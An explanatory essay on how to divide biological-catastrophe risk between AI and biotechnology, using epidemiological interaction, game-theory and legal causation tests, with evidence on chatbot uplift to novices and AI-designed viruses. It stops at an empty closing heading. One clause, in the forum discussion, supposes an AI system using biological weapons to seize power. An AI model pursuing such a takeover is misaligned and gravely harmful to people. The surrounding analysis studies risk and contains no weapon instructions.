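# Splitting biological risk between AI and biotechnology

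## What is being asked when someone asks how much biological risk is due to AI?

Biological risk is the yearly probability that humans cause an epidemic that kills more than a stated number of people. It includes deliberate attacks and accidents, such as laboratory escapes, but excludes diseases that reach humans naturally. The probability depends on the stated number, because an outbreak that kills a hundred people is far more likely than one that kills a million. Some writers use a broader definition. *Anticipating Biological Risk* (Batalis, 2024), for example, also counts natural diseases and toxins as biological threats, although toxins do not spread from person to person.

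Biotechnology raised concern about biological risk before AI did. Concern about AI grew when chatbots began to answer technical questions about biology and specialised programs began to design biological molecules. Both technologies are now advancing, and people ask how much of the risk is "due to AI" and how much is due to cheaper, better biotechnology, usually expecting a percentage.

### What each technology contributes

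Biotechnology supplies the physical means. Researchers can read genetic material (find the order of its chemical letters), edit it and make it from scratch, and companies sell them the equipment or produce DNA to order. *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), an assessment by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, attributes much of the field's recent acceleration to better techniques for measuring, editing and engineering. The skills have spread too. *AI and Biorisk*, an explainer by Batalis for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), reports that more than 75,000 people have taken part in iGEM, an international competition in which student teams build working biological systems.

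AI contributes knowledge and designs. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, learn from text and can explain a concept in plain words or suggest why an experiment failed. Biological design tools learn from biological data and propose new molecules or predict how existing ones behave. Batalis expected the two to help different people. Novices gain most from chatbots, which save them from having to find and piece together scattered sources, while trained scientists mostly save time. Design tools, at least as of autumn 2023, required both scientific and programming knowledge, so they would probably help mainly experts. She also noted that people who had assumed biological weapons were out of their reach may try to get one if they believe, even wrongly, that chatbots have made it easier.

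AI and biotechnology are connected even before anyone misuses them. AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, learned from about 200,000 protein structures that laboratories had worked out by experiment. Better laboratory methods therefore lead to better AI, and anyone who imagines a world with today's AI but older biotechnology has to ignore this dependence.

### Why one is often little use without the other

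The 2025 National Academies committee organised its work around the cycle that biological engineers follow: design something, build it, test it, learn from the result and start again. It judged that AI helps most at the beginning, with ideas and designs. Building means turning a computer file into a physical object, and the committee argued that design tools do not ease this bottleneck, though it thought that automated laboratories might one day do so. Unlike a fake news story, which can do harm as soon as a program has written it, a biological design harms nobody until someone produces the thing designed.

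The committee found less cause for concern as the designs became more complex. Tools of the time could already design simple toxins, a danger that the committee expected to stay local. They could model only narrow features of existing pathogens, partly because the data were scarce and noisy, and no tool could design a virus from scratch. These findings do not establish what share of biological risk is due to AI. The committee left general chatbots out of its scope, so it assessed only one of AI's two contributions. It also judged only technical capability, whereas risk also depends on who intends harm, what resources they have and how well others can respond. For those factors, it referred readers to a 2018 National Academies framework.

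Equipment and materials are also useless to someone who doesn't know what to do with them. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can supply that knowledge by randomly assigning 153 novices to work in a real laboratory with or without access to them. Across the tasks, novices with access did an estimated 1.4 times as well as the others, but the interval around that estimate ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with a modest loss as well as a large gain. The benefit is much clearer on written biology questions, where novices with language models were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet.

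Hands-on skill, which is hard to convey in text, probably explains part of the gap between written and laboratory performance. Bad advice also explains some of it. SecureBio and RAND, two research organisations, analysed the participants' transcripts and found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI*. Newer models could plausibly give better advice, but it is less obvious that they could make up for a lack of hands-on skill.

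Since the committee finished its work, its argument about physical production has held up better than its finding on viruses. In August 2026 The New York Times (2026) reported that scientists at the Arc Institute had used an AI model named Evo to write complete genomes for new viruses. They chose relatives of a virus that infects only bacteria, and excluded viruses of humans, animals and plants from Evo's training data. Evo generated about 700,000 candidates. The team made 285 of them, and 16 became working viruses. Oliver Crook, a protein chemist at Oxford who took no part in the study, cautioned that the new viruses closely resemble natural ones. The committee had recommended a fresh assessment of weapons risk if a model could "predictably generate" a new virus able to copy itself. Sixteen successes out of 285, within one small and well-studied family, are still short of predictable, but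 much closer to it than anything the committee knew of.

The experiment is also a small and harmless case of joint necessity. Nobody could tell from the sequences alone which 16 would work, so the team had to make the DNA and put it into bacteria. But without Evo, there would have been no such sequences to make. It is hard to say what fraction of those 16 viruses is due to the model and what fraction to the laboratory, and splitting biological risk between AI and biotechnology is hard for the same reason.

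Evidence on language models has moved less decisively. In 2025 several companies released models with stronger safeguards because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices who wanted to make biological weapons, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. That result depends on the limits of the tests as well as on what the models can do. The International AI Safety Report itself describes great uncertainty about how much such abilities raise the real-world risk, given the practical barriers, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

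### Where AI is not needed

Some routes to biological harm do not require AI. Batalis argues that experienced scientists can recreate or alter known pathogens using only their training and the published literature. She says even novices can find the basic information without a chatbot, although they may lack the practice to use it. Accidents can also happen without AI. Axios' *A convergence of biological risks* reports that Ashish Jha, who coordinated President Biden's COVID response, worries most about an accidental release from a deliberate weapons programme, and a state that runs such a programme has its own experts.

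"Jointly necessary" therefore fits only some scenarios. Making a pathogen takes know-how and physical means. AI is one source of know-how, alongside a degree or a knowledgeable colleague. Recent biotechnology is one source of physical means, alongside older methods and established laboratories. The two advances are jointly necessary for someone who has neither the training nor an established laboratory and who would have failed with only one of them. For a well-funded state programme, both may be merely convenient. How much of the total risk comes from people who need both is an empirical question that is hard to answer.

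### Who wants a percentage

People who ask how much biological risk is due to AI are often deciding where to donate or work. In *Ajeya's Quick takes*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, Ajeya (2025) suggested that many generalists working on AI safety should probably move to biosecurity. She put existential risk (human extinction or an equally permanent disaster) at roughly 20–30% from AI and 1–3% from biology, but considered biology far more neglected. A reader asked whether the 1–3% included biological catastrophes that AI had helped to cause. Ajeya, who had largely taken the numbers from a colleague, guessed that it included catastrophes caused by people using AI to devise worse weapons, but excluded those caused by an AI system using biological weapons to try to seize power. Someone who sorted these cases differently would get different figures for "AI" and "bio" even with the same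 beliefs about the world.

Another contributor to the same forum asked directly how large the overlap is. They had noticed prominent people using AI-made bioweapons as an example of the dangers of AI, but had found no estimate of how much of the danger comes from such weapons. They thought an estimate could help grant-makers divide their funds and help people choose a problem to work on. It would also let those who use the example in public say whether it is typical.

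With nothing better to hand, the contributor turned to the forecasting website Metaculus, where users had estimated what would be the cause if a global catastrophe occurred (the loss of at least a tenth of humanity within five years). The forecasts were:

| Cause of the catastrophe | Forecast |
|---|---|
| AI | 34% |
| Nuclear war | 30% |
| Biotechnology | 27% |
| Something else | 21% |
| Natural pandemic | 11% |
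| Climate change or geoengineering | 6% |
| Nanotechnology | 3% |
| Total | 132% |

If every catastrophe fell under exactly one heading, the total would be 100%. The contributor suspected overlaps between the headings, and also allowed that different people had answered the different questions, which could spoil the sum without any overlap at all. (Shares can also exceed 100% for a perfectly sound reason, since one event can have two necessary causes.)

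The contributor then guessed that about half of the biotechnology catastrophes would also count as AI catastrophes, and concluded that almost half of AI risk might be biological, which seemed suspiciously high. That conclusion is about the biological share of AI risk, whereas the original question is about AI's share of biological risk. Half of the 27% biological total is 13.5 points, which is 50% of biological risk but only about 40% of the 34% AI total. (The contributor rounded the overlap up to 15 points, hence "almost half".) If AI became ten times more dangerous in ways unrelated to biology, the biological share of AI risk would fall sharply, but AI's share of biological risk would not change. A grant-maker in AI safety who wonders whether to fund biosecurity may want to know the biological share of AI risk; someone already working on epidemics probably does not.

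### Level, change and share

"How much" can refer to a level of risk, a change in risk or a share of either, and people slide between them easily.

A level is the probability itself, such as 1% a year. It has to specify a period as well as a death toll, because a steady 1% a year comes to nearly 10% over ten years. Ajeya's 1–3% is a level, though not a yearly one. A change is the difference between two levels, measured in percentage points. Reporters at Axios made a claim about change, without a number, when they wrote that AI, biological breakthroughs, high-risk research, geopolitical tension and a weakened public health sector "all heighten the risk" of a lethal human-made pathogen. A share is one part of the risk, or of a rise in it, divided by the whole. The Metaculus forecasts are shares.

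AI's share of biological risk can be the same whether the total risk is large or small. AI could account for 70% of a yearly risk of one in a hundred or of one in ten million, and the sensible responses to the two would differ a good deal. The share can also stay the same when the risk falls. If better vaccines halved the risk both with AI and without it, they would save a great many lives in expectation, but AI's share would not change.

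A statement about change compares two levels. Researchers can try to estimate one of them from the world as it is. The other is the level in a reference world, an imagined world without the cause in question. No one can observe that world, and researchers could imagine it in more than one way.

The four-world table shows the candidates side by side, using the yearly biological risk in four possible worlds. The numbers are invented to make the arithmetic easy to follow and are not estimates of the real danger.

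| | Without the biotechnology advance | With the biotechnology advance |
|---|---|---|
| Without the AI advance | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| With the AI advance | 0.2% | 1.0% |

In the top left cell neither advance has happened, but states, skilled individuals and careless laboratories could still cause an epidemic by older means, so the risk is 0.1% a year. In the bottom left cell AI has arrived but biotechnology has not advanced. More people know what to do, but the physical work is as slow and expensive as ever, so the risk rises only to 0.2%. In the top right cell biotechnology has advanced without AI. Trained people can do more for less money, but untrained people still don't know what to do, and the risk is 0.3%. The bottom right cell, which represents the actual world, has both advances and a risk of 1.0%.

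The AI advance alone adds 0.1 percentage points to the original 0.1% risk, and the biotechnology advance alone adds 0.2. Together they raise the risk to 1.0%, which is 0.6 points more than the 0.4% we would get if the two effects simply added up. Those 0.6 points are the interaction, the part of the joint effect that neither advance produces alone. One can think of them as the risk from people who would have failed with only one of the advances.

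The risk in the actual world is 1.0%, as stipulated in the table, but AI's contribution depends on the reference world. Removing AI from the actual world while keeping the biotechnology lowers the risk from 1.0% to 0.3%, a drop of 0.7 points, or 70% of today's level. Adding AI to a world with neither advance raises the risk by 0.1 points, or 10% of today's level. Both calculations are correct. Anyone who says that AI accounts for 70% of biological risk in this example has chosen, perhaps without realizing it, the top right cell (biotechnology without AI) as the reference world.

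## Why can two causes each account for most of the same risk?

In the four-world table, 70% of today's risk depends on AI. Without the biotechnology advance, the yearly risk would fall from 1.0% to 0.2%, so 80% of today's risk depends on biotechnology. Both shares are correct, even though they add up to 150% of the same risk. Epidemiologists encountered this puzzle decades ago because most diseases have several causes, and their explanation also applies to epidemics that people cause.

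### One case, several necessary causes

In 1976 the epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman proposed a model of disease based on what he called sufficient causes. A sufficient cause is a combination of conditions, known as component causes, that together inevitably produce the disease. Earlier definitions, which Pearce and Vandenbroucke (2020) collect in their *Educational note* on types of causes, dealt with one factor at a time. In 1957, for example, Abraham Lilienfeld counted a factor as a cause if reducing people's exposure to it also reduced the disease. In Rothman's model, a disease can have many sufficient causes, and the same factor can belong to several of them. A younger woman's heart attack may come from a combination that includes smoking and oral contraceptives, while an older man who has never used either may have one from a different combination.

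A case occurs when every component of some combination of causes is present. Removing any one component prevents the case, unless a different combination is complete in the same person. Each component therefore accounts for all the cases that its combination produces. If a combination has three components, their shares add up to 300%, because removing any one of them would prevent the same cases.

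A human-caused epidemic fits the same model. One combination might consist of a person who wants to do harm, knowledge they can get only from AI, physical means they have only because of recent biotechnology, and a health system that fails to contain the outbreak. A government weapons programme with its own experts and established laboratories would belong to a different combination that includes neither advance. In Rothman's model, the intention and the health system's failure are causes just as the two technologies are. People who ask for a split between AI and biotechnology leave those components out, usually without giving a reason.

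### Thirty-five cases of lung cancer

Pearce and Greenland (2022), in a commentary on the history of these ideas, work through an invented example with two causes of lung cancer. Their table gives the number of cases to expect among 1,000 people over ten years:

| | No asbestos | Asbestos |
|---|---|---|
| Non-smokers | 1 | 5 |
| Smokers | 10 | 35 |

Take 1,000 smokers who have also worked with asbestos, 35 of whom develop lung cancer. One of them would have developed it without either exposure. Asbestos alone would have caused another 4 cases, and smoking alone another 9. The remaining 21 people would not have developed lung cancer if either exposure had been missing.

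If nobody in the group had smoked, the 9 and the 21 would not have become ill, which is 30 of the 35 cases, or 86%. If nobody had worked with asbestos, the 4 and the 21 would not have become ill, which is 25 cases, or 71%. The percentages add up to 157% because both counts include the 21. (The published text gives 61% and a total of 147%, but 25 out of 35 is 71%.) Removing both exposures would prevent 34 of the 35 cases, or 97%, so the total does not measure their combined effect.

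The two exposures need not occur at the same time. Pearce and Greenland describe someone who smokes at 18 to 20, works with asbestos from 45 to 65, and gets a cancer that required both exposures. Coming last does not give asbestos a larger part in the cancer than smoking. Similarly, AI chatbots arrived after much of the progress in biotechnology, which makes it easy to attribute a rise in risk to them just because they are more recent.

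How strong a cause appears also depends on how common the causes it acts with are, a point Rothman and Greenland (2005) draw from the component model in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*. In the table, asbestos adds 4 cases per 1,000 non-smokers and 25 per 1,000 smokers. The same asbestos exposure therefore adds about 6 cases per 1,000 workers if a tenth of them smoke, and about 14.5 if half do. Similarly, cheaper laboratory equipment could increase AI's effect on biological risk even if no company released a better model.

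The 21 is the number of people who needed both exposures only if, as Pearce and Greenland assume, the group included nobody for whom either exposure alone would have been enough. To illustrate, they imagine a group of two. One person falls ill after either exposure, and the other only after both. Each exposure alone makes half the group ill, and both together make everyone ill. Because 50% and 50% add up to 100%, the causes seem not to interact, even though one of the two people needed both. The percentages would be the same if one person were susceptible only to smoking and the other only to asbestos. Risk figures therefore give only the number of people who need both causes minus the number for whom either would do.

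### Dividing the rise

The four-world table allows the same sorting. The yearly risk rises by 0.9 percentage points between the world with neither advance and the world with both:

0.9 = 0.1 (AI alone) + 0.2 (biotechnology alone) + 0.6 (interaction)

This works for any four risks. Write p00 for the risk with neither advance, p10 with AI only, p01 with biotechnology only and p11 with both. Then

p11 − p00 = (p10 − p00) + (p01 − p00) + (p11 − p10 − p01 + p00)

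The last bracket is the interaction, and VanderWeele and Knol (2014) measure it with the same expression in *A Tutorial on Interaction*. The equation is true by algebra, whatever the facts about AI and biotechnology.

A two-way split has to assign the 0.6 to AI, biotechnology or both. If λ (lambda), a number between 0 and 1, is the fraction assigned to AI, then AI's part of the rise is 0.1 + 0.6λ and biotechnology's part is 0.2 + 0.6(1 − λ). The two parts add up to 0.9 for every λ.

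| Fraction of the interaction assigned to AI | AI's part (points) | Biotechnology's part (points) | AI's share of the rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.8 | 11% |
| One third | 0.3 | 0.6 | 33% |
| Half | 0.4 | 0.5 | 44% |
| All | 0.7 | 0.2 | 78% |

There is a case for each row. If AI gets none of the interaction, its share is its first-in effect, the risk it adds when it arrives before biotechnology has advanced. If it gets all of the interaction, its share is its last-in effect, the risk it adds when the biotechnology is already there. Giving AI a third divides the interaction in the same 1:2 ratio as the separate effects of AI and biotechnology. With two causes, the Shapley value, a rule from game theory, gives each cause half of the interaction.

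We can't use data to choose among the rows, because λ does not appear in any of the four risks. Two people could agree on every number in the four-world table, yet one could attribute 11% of the rise to AI and the other 78%. They could not settle this by rerunning history many times, even if they withheld AI in some runs, the biotechnology advance in others and both in others still. The reruns would only give them precise estimates of the four risks, which they already agree on.

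Examining epidemics one by one would not help either. If an epidemic needed both advances, an investigator could establish that it would not have happened without AI and would not have happened without the new biotechnology, but there would be nothing further to find out about how to divide the risk between them.

How much room this leaves depends on the size of the interaction. The table below compares the four-world example with two extreme cases, which are also invented. All figures are percentage points of yearly risk.

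| | Neither | AI only | Biotechnology only | Both | Rise | AI's part of the rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No interaction | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Four-world table | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 to 0.7 |
| Pure joint necessity | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0 to 0.9 |

Without interaction, AI adds 0.1 points whether it arrives before or after the biotechnology, so a third of the rise is due to AI on any sensible reading. With pure joint necessity, neither advance does anything by itself, and AI's share of the rise can be any figure from 0% to 100%. Swapping the labels "AI" and "biotechnology" would leave all four risks unchanged, so the figures can't be used to tell which contributed more. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* includes a medical example of this kind from Judea Pearl and Dana Mackenzie. A drug activates certain proteins in the body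 and then attacks the disease together with them. Neither works without the other, so the whole benefit comes from their interaction.

Biological risk probably lies between the extremes, since some people could cause an epidemic without advances in AI or biotechnology and others would need both. The more of the risk comes from people who need both, the wider the range of defensible ways to split it between the two.

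As in the lung cancer example, the 0.6 points are a net figure. They equal the risk from attackers who need both advances minus the risk from any who could manage with either one alone. Someone might be in the second group if AI let them get by with older equipment and newer equipment let them get by with less knowledge. That group can account for at most 0.1 points, because AI alone adds no more than that, so the risk from people who need both could be up to 0.7 points. This assumes that neither advance ever prevents an epidemic. If AI also helps develop vaccines, every cell that includes AI shows the harm minus that benefit.

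### Giving interaction its own line

One way to avoid choosing λ is to report the interaction separately. *Attributing effects to interactions* (VanderWeele and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2014) gives a method for two independent exposures, meaning that people with one are just as likely as other people to have the second. The method divides the total effect of one exposure into its effect when the second is absent and a component due to interaction. On the difference scale, this component is the interaction multiplied by the proportion of people who have the second exposure.

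At the rates in the lung cancer table, if a tenth of asbestos workers smoke, asbestos causes 6.1 extra cases per 1,000. Of these, 4 would occur even if no one smoked, and the other 2.1, or 34%, are due to interaction. If half of the workers smoke, interaction accounts for 10.5 of 14.5 extra cases, or 72%. The method gives a definite answer for each population, but the answer depends on how many of the workers smoke.

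In the four-world table, the biotechnology advance is either present or absent for the whole world. AI's effect in the actual world is 0.7 points, 0.1 of which AI would have had anyway and 0.6 of which is interaction. The interaction makes up 86% of the effect. The rise from both advances together can go on three lines in the same way:

| Source of the rise | Points | Share of the rise |
|---|---|---|
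| AI alone | 0.1 | 11% |
| Biotechnology alone | 0.2 | 22% |
| Both together | 0.6 | 67% |

These shares add up to 100% without an invented rule, but they are only as accurate as the four risks used to calculate them. They also depend on the denominator, and epidemiologists often divide the interaction by the total risk of people with both exposures. Kalilani and Atashili, in *Measuring additive interaction using odds ratios*, call this ratio the attributable proportion due to interaction. For the four-world table, it is 60% instead of 67%.

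The line for interaction is useful because, as VanderWeele and Knol point out, people who cannot act on the exposure that worries them may be able to act on the one it interacts with. In the four-world table, a government that could not control AI models would still remove 0.6 of AI's 0.7 points if it kept all the new biotechnology out of dangerous hands. It would also remove the 0.2 points that biotechnology adds alone.

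Independence is hard to satisfy here because AI and biotechnology affect each other, as AlphaFold's reliance on laboratory data showed. The three-line table nevertheless treats them as if someone could change one without changing the other. VanderWeele and Tchetgen Tchetgen discuss other decompositions for settings in which one exposure affects the other.

### Whether causes interact depends on the scale

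So far, the interaction has been the number of percentage points left over after adding the separate effects. Researchers also measure effects as ratios, which changes the amount left over.

Suppose that AI alone doubles the yearly risk from 0.1% to 0.2%, biotechnology alone triples it to 0.3%, and the two together multiply it by six, to 0.6%. On the ratio scale there is no interaction, because two times three is six. On the difference scale, the separate effects of 0.1 and 0.2 percentage points add up to 0.3, but the risk rises by 0.5, so the interaction is 0.2 points. The actual world in the four-world table has a risk of 1.0%, which is more than either adding or multiplying the separate effects would give, so its two advances interact on both scales.

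VanderWeele and Knol report that, whatever the numbers, two causes that both have an effect must interact on the additive scale, the multiplicative scale, or both. Multiplying the separate effects predicts a joint risk of p10 × p01 / p00, while adding them predicts p10 + p01 − p00. These predictions differ by (p10 − p00)(p01 − p00) / p00, which is zero only if one of the causes has no effect, so when both have an effect the observed risk can't match both predictions. Saying only that AI and biotechnology "interact" is therefore not very informative, because the same is true of any two causes that affect the risk.

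The direction of an interaction can also depend on the scale. VanderWeele and Knol use data on smoking and asbestos that Hilt and colleagues published in 1986. The risk of lung cancer was 0.11% for non-smokers without asbestos exposure, 0.67% for non-smokers with it, 0.95% for smokers without it and 4.50% for people with both. Adding the separate effects predicts a joint risk of 1.51%, far below the observed 4.50%, while multiplying them predicts about 5.8%, which is above it. Researchers using the same data could therefore report either that the two causes reinforce each other or that their joint effect is smaller than expected.

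VanderWeele and Knol prefer the difference scale for public health decisions. If a city can remove asbestos from only some homes, it will save more lives by starting with smokers, whose risk falls by about 3.6 percentage points, compared with 0.6 for non-smokers. Choosing by ratio would wrongly put non-smokers first, because asbestos multiplies their risk by about six and smokers' risk by less than five. The difference scale is also the better default for epidemics, because the number of lives saved depends on how many percentage points of risk are removed. However, *Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)* cautions that neither the additive (difference) nor the multiplicative (ratio) model points to a particular biological mechanism.

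When the effects of AI and biotechnology multiply, logarithms give a unique split, but of the logarithm of the risk rather than the risk itself. If AI doubles the risk, biotechnology triples it and both together multiply it by six, then the logarithms of 2 and 3 add up to the logarithm of 6. AI's share of that logarithm is about 39% and biotechnology's is 61%. In points, AI's part of the 0.5-point rise can still be anything from 0.1 to 0.3, because 0.2 points of the rise require both advances.

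### Bricks, mortar and forces

In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, the geneticist Richard Lewontin (1974) argued that this is more than a problem of measurement. He said people tend to confuse asking which of two alternative causes produced a result with asking how much each of several causes contributed to it. Evidence can in principle answer the first question, but he thought the second had an answer only if the causes were independent. If two men lay bricks, their employer can measure each man's contribution by counting the bricks he laid. If one man only prepares mortar for the other, comparing the amount of mortar with the number of bricks would be an absurd way to work out what each contributed. It would also be absurd to assign some inches of a man's height to his genes and the rest to his environment.

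Geneticists could not divide one person's height between genes and environment, so they divided the variation in height across a population into a part that goes with genetic differences and a part that goes with environmental ones. Lewontin objected that such figures depend on who is in the population. A similar study of epidemics might compare countries. If every country had the new biotechnology and only some had AI, all the variation in risk would go with AI. If every country had AI and only some had the biotechnology, it would all go with biotechnology. This could happen even if the risks with neither technology, with each alone and with both were the same in the two studies. The figures are also a poor guide to action. Lewontin noted that even if genes accounted for all the variation in a trait, a simple change in the environment could still alter the trait completely.

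He makes one exception. When effects are additive, meaning that one cause makes the same difference whatever the state of the other, studying variation does reveal the effect of each cause. He was suspicious of people who assume additivity because their data seem to fit it, since data from a narrow range of conditions usually understate the interaction. His warning applies to AI and biotechnology. If AI models have so far made little difference to people with old equipment, that is weak evidence about how much they would help people with new equipment.

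In *Apportioning causal responsibility* (1988), the philosopher Elliott Sober starts with a particle that accelerates because of both gravity and electricity. Physicists can work out which matters more, because one law gives the gravitational force and another gives the electrical force. Suppose both forces pull in the same direction, and gravity alone would give an acceleration of 3 units and electricity alone 1. Together they give 4, and gravity is responsible for three quarters of it. Gravity adds 3 whether or not the electrical force is present, so every method gives the same split. In the four-world table, there are no separate laws for the risk from know-how and the risk from equipment, and in an epidemic that needed both, neither would have caused anything alone.

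Some philosophers accept Lewontin's criticism of the study of variation but still think causes can be compared. More than thirty years after Lewontin, Northcott extended the criticism and proposed a different measure of causal strength to replace the one Lewontin attacked. A better measure could settle what "strength" should mean, but it could not add any information beyond the four risks.

### Is an agreed convention good enough?

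Health researchers have often divided causes anyway. Krieger (2017), in *Health Equity and the Fallacy of Treating Causes of Population Health*, writes that clear refutations of the practice go back eighty years and asks why it persists. One of her examples is Richard Doll and Richard Peto's influential 1981 study of the causes of cancer. She also discusses a 2015 article in *Science* that attributed two thirds of cancer to chance, and the County Health Rankings, a popular American website that compares the health of counties. The National Academies list all three among works that add the fractions up to 100%.

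A convention for dividing risk between two causes can be useful even if it doesn't measure how much each one contributed. If one man supplies the bricks for a wall and another supplies the mortar, they can agree to split their pay evenly without believing that each built exactly half of it. Courts also need a convention when they divide damages between defendants. Strassfeld's *Causal Comparisons* examines several meanings of the claim that one cause was "more important" than another, to see whether such comparisons could help apportion legal responsibility. Statistics need conventions too. The Global Burden of Disease, a project that estimates how much health people lose to each disease, assigns every loss to one cause, which avoids double counting and lets the totals add up. *On the Unfairness of the 'Fair-share Principle' for Health Research* traces this practice to doctors' practical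 need to give each dead patient one cause of death.

Removing a cause would prevent exactly the amount of risk assigned to it only if the causes were independent, which the same article says is rarely so. Suppose a convention splits the interaction in the four-world table evenly and credits AI with 0.4 points of the rise. Perfect safeguards on AI would lower the risk by 0.7 points if the biotechnology were still as dangerous as ever, but by only 0.1 points if someone had already made it safe.

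In a commentary on splits that add up to 100%, Frakt, Jha and Glied (2020) found few strengths and many limitations, and concluded that such splits are not useful for guiding policy. Their conclusion holds for decisions about what to prevent. It applies less to splits used only to divide a bill or to avoid double counting in a set of accounts, provided the publisher states the rule behind the split.

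Pearce and Greenland recommend that researchers present the separate and joint effects of two causes in full, as in their table of smokers and asbestos workers. Readers could then apply whichever rule suits their purpose. For AI and biotechnology, that would mean publishing the risk with neither, with AI alone, with biotechnology alone and with both, and nobody can observe the first three cases.

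## What would the risk be without AI?

To know AI's effect on biological risk, we have to work out what would have happened without it. Courts often face the same kind of question, because they normally have to find that a person's conduct caused an injury before making that person pay for it. The standard test is whether the injury would have happened without the conduct, but lawyers know of many cases in which this test gives the wrong answer.

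### The but-for test

Under the but-for test, an act caused a harm if the harm would not have happened without the act. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, the test appeals to lawyers because it isolates whether the act made a difference to the outcome, which people care about.

The but-for test can be very hard to apply. Suppose someone destroys a life preserver on a tug, and a crewman later falls overboard and drowns. Even with the life preserver there, somebody would have had to think of it, throw it in time and get it close enough for him to reach. Courts often can't tell whether all that would have happened, so some of them in effect consider only whether the harm would have been as likely without the act.

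This probabilistic form suits biological risk because it does not require an epidemic to have happened. AI's but-for effect is the risk with AI minus the risk without it. In the four-world table, this is 1.0% minus 0.3%, or 0.7 percentage points, the same as AI's last-in effect. The but-for effect of the biotechnology advance is 0.8 percentage points.

A large but-for effect does not single out AI or biotechnology, because many things pass the but-for test. One of the encyclopedia's examples is the oxygen in the air over England, without which the English would not have defeated the Spanish Armada. Much of today's biological risk would also disappear without electricity.

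### Two fires and one house

The best-known failure of the but-for test involves two fires that merge and burn down a house, when either alone would have destroyed it. Because the house would have burned down without either one of them, neither fire counts as a cause under the test, but courts reject that conclusion.

The same thing can happen to risks. The numbers in this table are invented. In each row, the two advances together raise the yearly risk from 0.1% to 1.0%.

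| | AI only | Biotechnology only | Both | AI's but-for effect | Biotechnology's but-for effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either advance is enough | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0 points | 0 points |
| Four-world table | 0.2% | 0.3% | 1.0% | 0.7 points | 0.8 points |
| Both advances are necessary | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.9 points | 0.9 points |

The two advances together cause a rise of 0.9 points in every row. Their but-for effects add up to zero if either advance alone is enough to cause the rise, and to 1.8 points, twice the rise, if both are necessary. The sum of the but-for effects therefore does not show how much the two advances did together.

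Lawyers have tried to fix the test by describing the harm in more detail. The house would have burned down anyway, but perhaps not at that minute or in that way. Wright and Puppe (2016), in *Causation*, object that this method can turn anything into a cause. If the description of an injury includes the victim's hat, the hat becomes necessary for the injury. Similarly, if an epidemic is described down to the day and the street, the weather would count as one of its causes.

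Another fix, from German criminal lawyers, is to remove all the competing conditions together. With both fires removed, the house would have survived, so both count as causes. Wright and Puppe point out that this test would also wrongly count a fire that arrived after the other had already destroyed the house, because removing both fires would still have saved the house.

The NESS test, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set", is a way to decide whether a condition caused a harm. H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré set out the idea in 1959, and Wright (1985) revised and named it in *Causation in Tort Law*. A condition is a cause if it belongs to a set of conditions that were all present and together enough for the harm, and the set would not have been enough without it. Suppose two fires reach a house at the same time, and either alone would have destroyed it. The first fire, the house,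 oxygen, dry fuel and a suitable wind form a set that is enough without the second fire. Removing the first fire makes that set insufficient, so the first fire is a cause, and by the same reasoning so is the second. A fire that arrives after the house has burned down is not a cause, because its set no longer includes a standing house.

The test also works where no single condition was necessary or sufficient. If three people vote for a motion that needs two votes, the motion would still have passed if any one of them had voted against it, and none of them could have passed it alone. Each vote is still a cause, because it and one of the other two are just enough to pass the motion.

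The NESS test is no use for dividing a risk, though, because its only results are "cause" and "not a cause". The oxygen passes the test along with the fire. Wright would also apply the test to contributions of very unequal size. Suppose a motion needs 10 votes, and one shareholder casts 10 in favour and another casts 5. The smaller shareholder's 5 votes and 5 of the larger one's make a set of exactly 10, so both shareholders caused the motion to pass, and the test doesn't show that one mattered more. Applied to an epidemic, the test would give the same list of causes as Rothman's model, but would not measure how much each one contributed.

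### Parfit's miners

One could still divide a harm equally among its causes. In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Parfit (1984) calls the corresponding idea about benefits the "share-of-the-total view" and argues that it leads people to do the wrong thing.

In his first example, floodwater is rising around a hundred miners in a shaft. Four people standing on a platform would provide enough weight to raise the lift, and four people are ready to go. You could join them, or you could go elsewhere and save ten other people by yourself. On the share-of-the-total view you should join, because each of the five rescuers would be credited with twenty lives, which is more than ten. But the other four would save all the miners without you, so if you joined them, the ten other people would die and no more miners would be saved.

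In his second example, the same rescue needs four people and you are the only possible fourth. You could instead save fifty people elsewhere on your own. Your share of the hundred miners is twenty-five, so on the share-of-the-total view you should go elsewhere, but then fifty more people die than if you had stayed.

Parfit shows how to repair the view by adjusting the shares. In the first example, joining reduces the shares of the other four from twenty-five lives each to twenty, a total loss of twenty that cancels your own share. In the second, joining raises the shares of the other three from zero to twenty-five each, and adding those seventy-five to your own twenty-five makes a hundred. After these adjustments, you are just comparing what happens if you join with what happens if you don't, which is the but-for test. Each of the four rescuers in the second example counts as saving all hundred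 miners, and Parfit sees no objection to that, since each does it with the help of the others.

The four-world table can lead to the same mistake. Splitting the interaction evenly attributes 0.4 points to AI, although perfect safeguards would remove 0.7. A foundation that relied on the split would fund a detection programme that removed 0.5 points instead of the safeguards.

Parfit thinks an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together do harm, even if it makes no difference by itself. If two people shoot a man at the same moment and either shot would have killed him, neither made a difference, but both acted wrongly. The set includes only the acts of the smallest group of people who could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. Otherwise Fred Astaire would be in the group, because the man would also have lived if both gunmen and Fred Astaire had acted differently.

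AI companies could be in the same position as the two gunmen. If two of them release models that give the same dangerous help, each can truthfully say that withholding its own model would have changed nothing, even though the but-for effect of the two models together may be large. A regulator who looked at one model at a time would therefore never find a reason to act.

### If the chatbot had not been there

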